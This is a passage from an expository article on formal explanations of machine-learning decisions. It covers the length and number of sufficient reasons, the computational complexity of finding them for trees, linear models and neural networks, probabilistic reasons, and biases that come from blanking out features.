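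On a breast-cancer dataset and two credit datasets, the shortest reasons averaged 4.0, 3.8 and 5.6 features when the other features could vary within a set range. Deleting features in the order they were listed gave averages of 16.6, 12.4 and 15.6. Starting with the features that affected the output least nearly matched the shortest length on one credit dataset (3.8) but hardly helped on the breast-cancer data (16.3). A list of sixteen features can therefore be irreducible even when another list of four would do just as well. This also matters for the image results, where nobody knows the shortest lengths.

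Bassan and colleagues also tried replacing each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This produced even shorter lists, of about three features, but the verifier confirmed only 31 per cent of them on one credit dataset and 25 per cent on the other. The samples had missed narrow peaks and dips in the outputs of the small networks.

Four to six features can be enough for a loan decision, at least with a model built to make the search easy. The evidence for text is thinner. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, computed the best possible sets of words for networks that judge whether a text is positive or negative, on texts of up to 100 words. Their guarantee covers limited changes to the embeddings of the left-out words (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network), but not replacing those words with arbitrary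 others. In a test on medical-safety questions in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, the reasons averaged 6.7 features, but those features were numbers in an embedding of the sentence, so a person couldn't read them as words.

Watson and colleagues worked with whole words. For one short text from a collection of film reviews, "read", "forget" and "movie" were enough for a positive prediction when a stand-in token could replace the other words. They also describe a prediction that changing almost any word would flip. A sufficient reason for that prediction must include every such word, so it can't be short. Anchors returned most of the words in that sentence.

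All of these networks are small by current standards. Queiroz and colleagues timed deletion on the "australian" credit data, using networks with 16 neurons per layer. Explaining a fixed set of applicants took 32 seconds with two hidden layers and more than 100 minutes with four. Bassan and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models, so the length of sufficient reasons in a large language model remains unmeasured.

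### How many reasons one decision can have

A committee of 21 people decides by majority, and all 21 vote yes. Any 11 of the votes guarantee the result, and no 10 do. The decision therefore has

$$\binom{21}{11} = 352{,}716$$

sufficient reasons, every one of them among the shortest. Bassan and colleagues proved in 2024 that in the worst case the number of shortest reasons for a single decision grows in proportion to $2^n/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features. The committee is such a worst case. No irreducible reason can contain another, and by a theorem that Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928, 21 items have at most 352,716 subsets of which none contains another. With 51 members, a unanimous vote would have about 248 trillion shortest reasons.

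The number of irreducible reasons for a majority vote grows with the margin. If 11 of 21 members vote yes, the only irreducible reason is all 11 yes votes, and each one was necessary. If 15 vote yes, any 11 of those votes form an irreducible reason, so there are 1,365.

The number of sufficient reasons for a decision is separate from their length. A parity function's output has only one sufficient reason, which includes every input feature, while an applicant rejected for failing six of the lender's twenty conditions has six sufficient reasons of one feature each.

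In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues found different reasons why a network classified an image of a digit as a 3, depending on the order in which they removed pixels. When they started from the top left corner, only the bottom part of the image remained, which they admit gives the user no reasonable hint of why the network chose a 3. Removing the pixels furthest from the centre first gave a second reason, and removing dark pixels first gave a third. All three reasons were true of the network, and no pixel could be dropped from any of them.

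A decision can have several irreducible reasons, which makes it hard to mark an explanation right or wrong. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), a study of small language models that look for reasons by querying a hidden rule, uses an exact checker that lists every irreducible reason for a decision. A model's answer counts as exactly right if it matches any of them. A test that accepted only one reason would have marked other true reasons as errors.

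A model as a whole, by contrast, has only one irreducible global sufficient reason. Suppose that $S$ and $T$ are both sufficient for every possible applicant. Take any two applicants who agree on the features that $S$ and $T$ share, and a third who has the first one's values on $S$ and the second one's values on $T$. The third must get the same decision as the first, because they agree on $S$, and the same decision as the second, because they agree on $T$. So the first two get the same decision, which means the shared features are sufficient by themselves. Two different irreducible sets are therefore impossible, and deletion ends at the same global reason whatever order it tries the features in.

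The argument fails for a single decision because $T$ guarantees the outcome only for people who share our applicant's values on $T$, and the second applicant may not. For example, AB and AC are both sufficient for the applicant with all five features, but A, the feature they share, is not sufficient by itself.

The proof also works only if the third applicant is possible. If a form asks for both age and date of birth, no applicant can have one person's age and another's date of birth. A model that uses both could have two irreducible global reasons, one with age and one with date of birth. Even when there is a single global reason, it is rarely short, because it has to include every feature that is necessary for at least one possible input, which for the committee means all 21 votes.

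### Choosing among true reasons

Anyone who gives a single list for a decision has therefore usually picked it from several, perhaps very many. The list can be true and still reflect the interests of whoever picked it. A lender who preferred not to mention B could tell the five-feature applicant that A and C were enough. La Malfa and colleagues' method lets the user require or forbid certain words in the list. They use this to look for bias. If no sufficient reason exists without a given word, the prediction depended on that word. But someone could also use this option to find a respectable reason and report only that one.

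One reply is that a model's explanation shouldn't have to be more complete than the explanations people accept from each other. Tim Miller concluded in a 2019 survey of philosophy and psychology research on explanation that people rarely expect the complete causes of an event and are used to selecting one or two. For example, people accept that faulty wiring caused a house fire without an investigator mentioning the oxygen in the air.

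The reply works well against the demand that an explanation include everything, but less well as a defense of short sufficient reasons. Faulty wiring was not sufficient for the fire, which also needed oxygen. The investigator has named something that made a difference, which is closer to a contrastive reason, and has left out a background condition the listener already knows about. The features missing from "A and C", by contrast, are substitutes, and the applicant has no way to guess that they exist. If two people each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, either shot was enough to kill the victim, but a report that mentioned only one would badly mislead its readers.

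A person who selects a cause can also consider what the listener wants to know, whereas deletion selects features based on the order in which it tries them. Whoever provides the list could partly fix this with one check per feature, testing whether changing that feature alone can flip the decision. If it can, no other feature could have taken its place on the list.

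## How hard is it to find the shortest sufficient reason?

Trying every possible list quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Suppose a model has 30 on/off features, and we want to know whether some set of five is a sufficient reason for a decision. There are 142,506 sets of five, and each leaves 25 features free, with about 34 million combinations of values. A computer that ran the model a billion times a second would need up to 80 minutes to check every combination for every set. With 60 features, the same search would take up to about six million years.

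A cleverer method might avoid most of this work. Complexity theory studies when such methods exist, and sorts problems by how fast the time needed to solve them grows with the size of the input.

### "There is" and "for all"

The question is whether *there is* a set of at most $k$ features such that, with their values fixed, the decision stays the same *for all* values of the other features. The "there is" and "for all" parts belong to different classes of problem.

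The easy problems make up the class P. For each one, some method finds the answer in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a short piece of evidence can prove any "yes". One example is whether changing at most $k$ features can flip the decision. Finding such a set of changes may be difficult, but anyone who has one can prove it works by making the changes and running the model once. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is simple, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying all the groups.

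For a problem in coNP, a "no" answer has short evidence. For example, one refused applicant who has both A and B proves that they are not a sufficient reason for an approval, whereas saying that they are sufficient is a claim about every possible applicant.

The class Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma two p") contains the problems with the whole pattern, "there is ... such that for all". For these problems, neither a yes nor a no has obvious short evidence. Even after someone proposes a short list of reasons, they still have to show that it works for all values of the other features. Proving that no short list exists requires a counterexample to every candidate.

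A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast method for it would give fast methods for everything else there. Complete problems are therefore the hardest in their class, but those for NP, coNP and Σ₂ᵖ lack fast methods only if P and NP are different, which nobody has proved. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, is 96 per cent confident that they differ. If they were equal, Σ₂ᵖ would equal P too, and every problem in the table below would have a fast method.

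Barceló and colleagues worked out where three questions about explanations fall for models with on/off features.

| Question | Decision trees and diagrams | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this list a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Can changing at most $k$ features flip the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |

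The diagrams in the first column are like decision trees, except that branches may merge. No path tests the same feature twice. A linear model adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold, as in the example with features A to E. ReLU networks are neural networks whose neurons output a weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

### Where the top of the ranking is exactly right

Linear models are the only ones in the table for which all three questions are easy. Suppose a lender's model adds 3 points for a steady job, subtracts 5 for a missed payment and subtracts 2 for an existing loan. It approves anyone whose total is 0 or more. An applicant with a steady job, no missed payments and an existing loan scores 1, so the model approves them.

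The first step in finding the shortest sufficient reason is to calculate how far changing each feature would lower the total. A missed payment would lower this applicant's total by 5 points, and losing the job would lower it by 3. Paying off the loan would raise it by 2, which counts as a fall of −2. From largest fall to smallest, the ranking is no missed payments, steady job, existing loan.

We then fix the features in that order, each time giving the unfixed features their worst values. With nothing fixed, the worst total is −7. Fixing "no missed payments" raises it to −2, which is still a refusal. Also fixing "steady job" raises it to 1, so these two features are sufficient together, though no single feature is sufficient on its own.

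The method works because of the form of the worst total. For a set $S$ of fixed features, with weights $w_i$ and values $x_i$, it is

$$\sum_{i \in S} w_i x_i + \sum_{i \notin S} \min(0, w_i).$$

Fixing a feature raises this total by an amount that doesn't depend on which other features are fixed. Here, fixing the missed payments adds 5 points, fixing the job adds 3, and fixing the loan adds none because it already has its worst value. Replacing fixed features with higher-ranked ones can't lower the total, so if the top $k$ features are not sufficient, no other $k$ features are either.

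One can also find the smallest change that flips the decision by changing features from the top of the same ranking until it flips. For the applicant with all five features A to E, fixing features from the top stops after A and B, and removing them from the top stops after A, B and C. Both lengths match the lists worked out by hand earlier.

Giving the top few features as the reasons for a decision is therefore exactly right for linear models, provided the features are ranked by the right score. Multiplying each weight by the feature's value, for instance, would give "no missed payments" a score of 0, because the number of missed payments is 0, and put the steady job first. Yet if the lender lowered the threshold to −2, having no missed payments would be enough on its own, while the steady job would not. The list also has to continue until the features on it guarantee the decision, however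 many that takes.

Above all, the features' effects have to add up, as they also do in the neural additive models that Bassan and colleagues studied.

### Cameras in a museum

Finding an input's shortest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which have a reputation for being easy to understand. The input's path through the tree may include many more features than the shortest sufficient reason. Barceló and colleagues proved the NP-completeness by building trees that encode dominating set, a known hard problem similar to covering a whole museum with as few cameras as possible.

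Suppose the rooms are numbered, and a camera in one room may also cover some higher-numbered rooms. A decision tree determines whether the museum passes a safety inspection. It checks the rooms from the highest number down until it reaches one without a camera, then checks whether a camera in another room covers that room. The museum passes if one does or if every room has its own camera. Otherwise, it fails.

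Now take a museum that has all its cameras. Any set of them that covers every room is enough to guarantee a pass, because whichever room the tree first finds without a camera, some camera in the set covers it. A set that leaves room 7 uncovered is not enough. If the museum keeps the cameras above room 7 and loses all the others outside the set, the tree will reach room 7, find nothing covering it and fail the museum.

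The shortest sufficient reason is therefore the smallest set of cameras that covers the whole museum, and finding such a set is NP-complete. The tree stays small, with one check per room and one for each room that a camera elsewhere covers, but the problem is hard because cameras overlap. How much a camera adds depends on which others are already in the set, so a fixed ranking can't find the smallest set the way it can for linear models.

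Deletion still finds an irreducible reason for a tree quickly, because each check is easy. A program removes the branches that contradict the listed values and checks whether all the remaining ends of the tree give the same decision.

For other models that people consider transparent, even finding an irreducible reason is hard. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) proved in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* that this is coNP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in coNP) for sets of if-then rules and for majority votes of many trees, even if every rule or tree is small. A person can read each rule easily, but a reason has to guarantee the decision for all the ways the rules can combine.

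### Logic inside a network

Neural networks are harder to explain because they can compute any logical formula. If an input $x$ is either 0 or 1, a ReLU neuron that receives $1 - x$ computes NOT. A neuron that receives the sum of $m$ such inputs, minus $m - 1$, computes AND, since it outputs 1 if all of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. These two operations are enough to build any formula, so answering a question about networks is at least as hard as answering the same question about formulas.

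Checking whether a list is a sufficient reason for a neural network's decision is coNP-complete, even if the list is empty. For a network that computes a logical formula, checking the empty list amounts to deciding whether the formula is true for all values of its variables, which is coNP-complete.

Barceló and colleagues showed that finding the smallest change that flips a network's decision is NP-complete, using a problem that resembles posting guards in a building. The network accepts a plan if every corridor has a guard at at least one end. For a plan with no guards, the minimum number of changes needed to flip the decision equals the minimum number of guards needed to watch every corridor, and finding that number is NP-complete.

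The proof for the shortest sufficient reason starts from a problem that Christopher Umans had shown to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. For the formula "(p and q) or (r and s and t)", with all five variables true, the problem is to find how few members of the last group, r, s and t, are enough to guarantee that the formula is true. All three are needed. But a network that computes the formula has a shorter sufficient reason, p and q, so finding its shortest reason doesn't solve Umans's problem.

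The proof gets around this by using more copies of p and q than the number of features allowed. To test whether two features from the last group are enough, it gives the network three copies of p and q and requires the formula to hold for each copy. Any list of two features leaves out at least one copy entirely, so for that copy only r, s and t can guarantee the formula, which is the case Umans's problem is about. For a limit of $k$ features, the proof uses $k + 1$ copies.

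These results are for on/off features. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues extended the Σ₂ᵖ result to continuous features, such as the brightness of a pixel. A counterexample can then be a record of which neurons are active, because the rest of the problem is a set of linear inequalities that a computer can solve quickly. They also showed that the problem becomes NP-complete if the features outside the list take baseline values, because checking a list then requires only one run of the model.

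### Four reasons at most

Finding changes that flip a decision often becomes manageable if the explanation is limited to four reasons. Ordyniak and colleagues point out that if the features are on/off and the model runs quickly, one can try every set of up to $k$ changes. An image with 784 black-or-white pixels has 306,936 pairs of pixels and about 80 million triples, and testing each pair or triple takes one run of the model.

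For a single decision tree, it is fast to check whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason, but the number of sets to check grows quickly with their size. With 100 features, there are 161,700 sets of three and about 17 trillion sets of ten. Ordyniak and colleagues proved that a method much faster than trying every set would also give a much faster way to find groups of mutual friends in a social network, so such a method is unlikely to exist.

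Limiting the list to a few features makes the number of possible lists manageable, but with a neural network, checking whether one of them is sufficient is still coNP-complete. For majority votes of trees, the problem also remains coNP-hard when the maximum list length $k$ is fixed, even if all the trees are small.

Barceló and colleagues note that all their hardness results for networks hold even for shallow ones, with a small, fixed number of layers. They did find a difference between shallow and deep networks on a finer scale of difficulty, which treats $k$ as much smaller than the network. On that scale, finding the smallest change that flips a decision is easier with 6 layers than with 36, provided that the weights have limited precision and an unproved conjecture about the scale is true. This is weak support for preferring shallow networks, because the result doesn't distinguish 6 layers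 from 12 and concerns flipping a decision rather than guaranteeing one.

### Settling for nearly the shortest

Bassan and colleagues proved that, under the usual assumptions, no fast method can guarantee even a rough approximation of the shortest list for every network, though a slightly longer list would do for most purposes. Let $n$ be the number of features and $\varepsilon$ any positive number. If the features not on the list can take any value in a range, finding a list within a factor of $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ of the shortest is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. If they take baseline or random values, finding one within even a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ is NP-hard.

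For an image of 784 pixels, the first factor is just under the square root of 784, which is 28. If the shortest reason has 10 pixels, a method with that guarantee could return almost 280, and even this guarantee is too much to ask in general. If the shortest reason has 28 pixels or more, the guarantee would be nearly worthless, because the whole image is at most 28 times as long as that reason.

The second factor is worse, at about 733 for the same image with $\varepsilon$ at 0.01. A list of all 784 pixels is at most 784 times as long as the shortest reason (unless the shortest reason is the empty list), so no fast method is guaranteed to do much better than listing everything. The theorems concern what happens as $n$ grows, so the figures for one image size only give a sense of scale.

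A variation on the proof that the baseline problem is NP-complete shows how the gap can be so large. Given a formula with 100 variables, we can build a network with 10,000 features, of which the formula uses only the first 100. The network accepts an input if the formula is true or all 10,000 features are present. The actual input has every feature, and the baseline has none.

If some combination of values makes the formula true, the features present in that combination are a sufficient reason with at most 100 members. If no combination does, the only sufficient reason is the full list of 10,000 features. A method whose answer was always less than 100 times as long as the shortest sufficient reason would therefore show whether the formula can be true, which is an NP-complete problem. Adding more features that the formula ignores can make the gap arbitrarily large relative to the 100 variables.

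The square root in the first theorem comes from the copying in the earlier proof. A formula with $m$ variables can turn into a network with as many as $n = m^2$ features, so a factor close to $m$ for the formula is only about $\sqrt{n}$ for the network.

### From the worst case to a trained network

A bank's network may still have short reasons for its decisions, and people may be able to find them. The theorems rule out only a method that is fast for every network and every input. The networks in the proofs encode logic puzzles and were not trained on loan data. Barceló and colleagues name the focus on worst cases as a limitation, and Bassan and colleagues say that their results don't directly apply to the running time of methods that use rules of thumb.

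How hard a reason is to find also has little to do with its length. The 10,000-feature network may well have a reason with 100 features or fewer, but it is hard to tell whether it does. The lender who requires all twenty conditions has a linear model, so the shortest reason for an approval is easy to find, even though it includes all twenty features.

In practice, programs often solve problems that are hard in the worst case. The best-known examples are SAT solvers, which look for values that make a logical formula true. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro note in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* that these programs have been very efficient at solving coNP-complete problems about explanations. A better worst-case result also may not help in practice. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the time needed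 to solve the hardest formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables. But Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm will never beat CDCL, an established method for solving such formulas.

The proofs leave open whether trained networks are easy cases, and the measurements described earlier are discouraging, since the time needed to check reasons rose steeply as networks got deeper. One response is to shrink the network before checking it. Bassan and colleagues do this in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* by merging neurons that behave similarly. The smaller network outputs a range that is certain to contain the original network's output. If the decision is the same throughout that range, the list is sufficient for the original network too. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, and the program has to try again with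 a less reduced network.

Another response is to study an easier question, as Calautti and colleagues do: which conditions must every approved applicant meet? If one were "must be male", it would reveal a bias. If every approved applicant must meet each of two conditions, they must also meet both together, so a program can test candidate conditions one at a time and keep all that pass, without choosing between competing lists. Testing a condition on a network is coNP-complete, a step below the Σ₂ᵖ-complete search for a shortest reason.

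Not requiring the *shortest* list helps in the same way. Finding an irreducible reason takes about one check per feature, and testing whether a given list is sufficient takes only one. For a network, that check is still coNP-complete, but this affects the two sides of a dispute differently. Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant that income and existing debts were enough for the refusal. One approved applicant with the same income and debts would prove the lender wrong, and finding that person requires no access to the network's weights. To prove the claim true, the lender would have to show that no such applicant could exist.

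## Does allowing exceptions make short reasons easier to get?

A lender could allow for that one approved applicant by claiming only that income and existing debts lead to a refusal in at least 98 cases out of 100. Income and debts would then be a δ-sufficient reason, as defined earlier, with δ = 0.98.

Researchers turned to reasons that allow exceptions mainly because exact reasons are often too long to use. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, cite psychological research suggesting that people can hold about seven pieces of information in mind but reason about only four or five that interact. In their invented example, guaranteeing a loan approval might take six facts, including account age and citizenship. But 98 per cent of applicants who share just two facts, their income and debt-to-income ratio, are approved.

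Allowing exceptions can shorten a reason far more than this. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a linear model with 1,000 features and a threshold of 1,250. The first feature has a weight of 1,000 and the others have a weight of 1 each. For someone who has every feature, an exact reason must include the first feature and 250 others. But if each of the others is present half the time, people with the first feature almost always have at least 250 others, so the first feature alone preserves the decision with a probability above 0.999999.

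### Counting the exceptions

These shorter lists are not easier to find. A single counterexample refutes an exact claim but is almost no help in testing a claim of 98 per cent. Checking the 98 per cent claim is a counting problem, because it requires knowing what share of all possible applicants with the same income and debts the model would refuse.

Complexity theorists use the class PP for questions about whether a majority of possibilities have some property. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) proved that deciding whether a δ-sufficient reason with at most $k$ features exists is NP^PP-complete for any δ with ½ ≤ δ < 1. NP corresponds to searching through possible lists of features, and PP to the counting needed to check each list. By a theorem of Seinosuke Toda, NP^PP contains all of Σ₂ᵖ, the class of the problem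 when no exceptions are allowed. So in the worst case, allowing exceptions makes the search no easier and probably makes it harder.

Much of the counting difficulty comes from near ties, such as a list that preserves the decision 94.9999 per cent of the time when δ is 95 per cent. Few users would care that such a list just misses the threshold. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore also study a version with a gap between two thresholds. If these are 95 and 90 per cent, a method must return "yes" if some short list reaches 95 per cent and "no" if every short list stays below 90. Either result is acceptable if the best short list falls between the two.

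Random sampling can now replace exact counting. A program fixes the listed features, draws 879 sets of random values for the rest, and accepts the list if the decision stays the same in at least 92.5 per cent of them. This test gives the wrong answer at most one time in three, and more samples can make errors as rare as needed. The number of samples doesn't depend on the number of features.

A method must still search through lists, and Wäldchen and colleagues proved that the gap doesn't remove the earlier limit on approximation. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a result much better than the full list. Their proof resembles the earlier one with the 10,000-feature network, where every feature off the list was absent. Random values would break that argument, because half of those features would be present. So the proof replaces each variable of the formula with many copies that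 count only if all of them are present. Ten free copies are all present in one draw out of 1,024, so random values behave almost like a baseline of zeros.

Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, extended the result to decision trees, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The theorem concerns what happens as the number of features grows, but an example with 10,000 features gives a sense of scale. No fast method can always distinguish cases where a list of ten features preserves the decision at least three times in four from cases where no list of fewer than 9,990 features preserves it even one time in four.

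### When adding a true fact lowers the odds

Deletion, which drops features one at a time, relies on the fact that adding a feature to an exact sufficient reason leaves it sufficient. This can fail for probabilistic reasons, because fixing another feature can lower the probability of the output. Consider a model with two on/off inputs that outputs yes unless $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0. Suppose both inputs are 1, so the output is yes. If all four input combinations are equally likely, the probabilities of a yes are as follows.

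| Inputs held fixed | Probability of yes |
|---|---|
| none | 0.75 |
| $x_1$ | 0.5 |
| $x_2$ | 1 |
| both | 1 |

Fixing $x_1$ at 1 lowers the chance of a yes because it excludes two inputs, both of which give a yes. Suppose δ is 0.75, so the empty list passes. If deletion tries to drop $x_2$ first, only $x_1$ remains and the chance of a yes is 0.5, so it keeps $x_2$. It then drops $x_1$ and finishes with $x_2$ on the list, even though the empty list would also pass.

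A second pass would solve the problem in this case, but not in every case. Suppose two features divide a lender's applicants into four groups of equal size. The lender approves everyone with neither feature, half of those with exactly one, and three quarters of those with both. For an approved applicant with both features and a δ of 0.65, the pair passes with 0.75, either feature alone fails with 0.625, and the empty list passes with about 0.69. A program that removes one feature at a time will stop if it reaches the pair, however many passes it makes, because it would have to drop both features together to get a shorter list that passes.

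For decision trees, deletion quickly finds irreducible exact reasons. But *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that, unless P equals NP, no fast method finds irreducible δ-sufficient reasons for all trees. Fast methods do exist for monotone trees, in which gaining a feature never turns a yes into a no, and for trees whose branches share few features with the rest of the tree.

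Linear models avoid this difficulty too. Subercaseaux and colleagues show that the ranking used earlier to find exact reasons also gives the shortest δ-sufficient reason if each feature is present half the time.

Calculating the exact probability that a list preserves the decision is a hard counting problem even for linear models, so Subercaseaux and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They also choose the threshold at random from a small interval around δ, so the true probability is unlikely to fall very close to it. Their method's running time grows only moderately with the number of features, but they report that 500 features already take a lot of computation if the threshold may shift by 0.1 and the method may fail one time in a hundred.

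A small change in the threshold can change the length of the list a lot. A is enough for the five-feature applicant at a δ of 0.93 but not at 0.95, and in the 1,000-feature model, raising δ by the last millionth to reach 1 adds 250 features. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that for any two thresholds, there are linear models for which the ratio between the two lengths grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of features. Whoever sets δ can therefore strongly affect how simple a decision looks. Subercaseaux and colleagues suggest that a company which promises a certain δ should aim slightly above it, because a weaker reason than promised could be misleading and cause legal trouble.

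### The whole model can be easier than one decision

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues compare reasons for one decision with reasons for a whole model. A *global δ-sufficient reason* is a set of features that, when fixed, preserves the model's decisions with probability at least δ on average over all inputs. For the two-input model, this average is 0.625 with nothing fixed, 0.75 with either input fixed and 1 with both. Fixing $x_1$ makes the model's yes less likely to be preserved when both inputs are 1, but the average still rises because the output is certain whenever $x_1$ is fixed at 0.

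Bassan and colleagues prove that fixing another feature never lowers the average for any model, so deletion works again. If the random inputs come from a fixed dataset, the average is also easy to calculate, because a program only has to compare each record with the records that match it on the listed features. The program can therefore find an irreducible reason for a whole model in polynomial time, even for a neural network. Finding one for a single decision, using the same kind of dataset, is still NP-hard for neural networks and collections of trees.

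The shortest global reason is also easier to approximate than the shortest reason for one decision. With a fixed dataset and independent features, a simple method that adds the most useful feature at each step finds a global reason whose length is within a bounded factor of the shortest. For one decision, no fast method can guarantee any bounded factor unless P equals NP, even if the dataset contains only one record.

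This helps someone who audits a model more than it helps an applicant. Fixing $x_1$ gives an average of 0.75, but only 0.5 for anyone whose $x_1$ is 1. The global reason also stops being unique once it allows exceptions. At a δ of 0.75, $x_1$ alone and $x_2$ alone are both irreducible reasons, and Bassan and colleagues show that some models have exponentially many such reasons.

A drawback of using a fixed dataset is that a field can count as a perfect global reason even if the model ignores it. For example, if every application has a different reference number, each record matches only itself on that field, so the reference number preserves every decision. In a small dataset, names or exact dates of birth could preserve nearly every decision too.

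### Short reasons for most inputs

The hardness results also leave room for fast methods that may fail on some inputs. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives a fast method that works for any model with on/off features and succeeds on most inputs drawn uniformly at random. The lists it returns may be longer than the shortest ones for those inputs. The limit on their length depends on the average length of the model's shortest exact reasons and on the error the user accepts, but not on the total number of features.

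The method relies on a decision tree that imitates the model. The full tree might be too large to build, but explaining one input requires only the path that input follows. At each step, the program adds to a list the feature that, once known, would make the model's output least sensitive to random changes in the remaining features. It then draws samples to check that the finished list is reliable enough.

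Blanc and colleagues contrast this with Anchors, which adds whichever feature raises the estimated probability most. Suppose the output depends only on whether two features out of 1,000 are equal. Neither feature alone helps predict the output, so all 1,000 look equally useless at the first step. Anchors may add all 998 irrelevant features before it has both relevant ones.

The guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds. The proof's limit on length includes the ninth power of 1 divided by the product of the accepted error and the accepted share of failures. If both are one in ten, this factor alone is $10^{18}$, so the limit allows a list of every feature on any real application form. The method may do much better than this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also covers only uniform inputs, which resemble a series of fair coin tosses. Few real populations are like this,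 and *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) calls the restriction a significant shortcoming.

### What fills the empty places

That complaint applies to any δ-sufficient reason, not just to one theorem, because whether such a reason is true depends on how the missing features are distributed. Koriche and colleagues let the user choose part of this distribution by setting how closely the random inputs should resemble the actual one. In their scheme, each feature that differs from the actual input makes a random input less likely by a fixed factor.

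The result for the five-feature applicant depends heavily on the factor chosen. When the factor is 1, all inputs are equally likely, and the empty list preserves the approval with probability 0.66. If each difference makes an input about 7.4 times less likely, each feature is absent only 12 per cent of the time, and the probability rises above 0.99. The empty list is then a 0.99-sufficient reason for the same model and applicant. Neither factor is wrong, so readers need to know which one the analyst used to interpret "99 per cent".

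For images and text, many methods instead use a blank baseline, such as black pixels or a placeholder word, and the resulting inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a network that detects brain tumours. It correctly outputs "tumour" for a full scan, but its output changes to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant regions and leave the tumour visible.

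Someone testing for sufficiency would conclude that the visible tumour was not enough for the diagnosis, when the black patches may have caused the change. The network also increasingly predicts "healthy" as more of a scan is blanked out, even if the blanking avoids the central areas where tumours are most likely to be. Researchers call this *missingness bias* and measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after random blanking.

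The measure probably counts some reasonable behaviour as bias. A doctor who could see only a corner of each scan would also fall back on the most common diagnosis, so the frequencies of the diagnoses would shift. That can't explain the scan with the visible tumour, but a high score alone doesn't show how misleading the blanks are.

Sridhar and colleagues measured the bias with a vision transformer on medical images, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on exam questions, and a collection of decision trees on tables of patient data. Other ways of removing features, such as filling image patches with the average colour or deleting words instead of replacing them, gave inconsistent results. Using the tree-based program's built-in support for missing values made the bias worse on two of the three tabular datasets.

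Their own remedy leaves the model unchanged and adds a small linear correction to its output scores, fitted so that a partly blanked input gets the answer the model gave for the full input. The correction reduced the bias on all three kinds of data, often by more than retraining the model on masked inputs did, without reducing accuracy. But any explanation then describes the model together with its correction. If a hospital uses the original model for its diagnoses, a list of reasons for the corrected model's answers could still be wrong about those diagnoses.

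### One word, or fifty pixels

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) had already shown how strange the surviving features can be in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They repeatedly removed the least important word from a text for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about the inventor. It gave the same correct answer when the question was reduced to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

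In Feng and colleagues' three tasks, the questions and sentences shrank to about two words on average. People's score on the reading task fell from 81 to 32 per cent with the shortened versions, and when asked to choose between the remaining words and randomly chosen words from the same text, they showed little preference. The model still had the full paragraph about Tesla, though, so "did" was enough only in combination with that paragraph.

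Feng and colleagues attribute the results to overconfidence. Training had rewarded the models for high confidence on normal sentences but never for low confidence on nonsense. In a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, the first word removed was "Broncos". A person could then no longer tell which team the question was about, but the model stayed just as confident. Further training that rewarded uncertainty on the shortened texts raised the average length of the shortened reading questions from 2.3 to 5.0 words without reducing accuracy on normal ones.

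Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found the same thing in images. They used SIS, one of the two methods whose lists mostly failed the verifier's test described earlier. On small photographs of 1,024 pixels, networks stayed at least 99 per cent confident with fewer than 5 per cent of the pixels kept and the rest replaced by the average colour. One network classified about 92.5 per cent of images correctly, both on the full photographs and on the 5 per cent versions. Four people shown such versions chose the correct category out of ten 19 per cent of the time.

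On larger photographs, a network needed about 9 per cent of the pixels to stay 90 per cent confident, and many of these pixels lay near the borders. In a picture of a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and in a picture of a traffic light, they showed the sky.

It is unclear whether the networks really depended on these pixels or whether the pixels only worked against a blank background. Carter and colleagues argue that the pixels reflect real patterns in the data. They trained new networks on only the 5 per cent versions, and these networks classified similar versions of unseen photographs almost as well as ordinary networks classify full ones. But the original network had chosen each set of pixels to support its own answer, so the choice itself could have revealed the answer to the new networks. Consistent with this, a second network of the same design, trained on full photographs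 from a different random start, was right only 26 per cent of the time on sets that the first classified with 95 per cent accuracy.

These lists passed the test they were built for, but hardly anyone would accept them as reasons. Discussing methods that favour sensible-looking explanations, Carter and colleagues conclude that a faithful method has to show meaningless pixels if the model relies on them. Someone who sees only the word "did" can at least suspect that the model barely depends on the question, while a list with "Tesla" and "money" in it would have looked reassuring.

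## Do the top-ranked features of attribution methods settle the decision?

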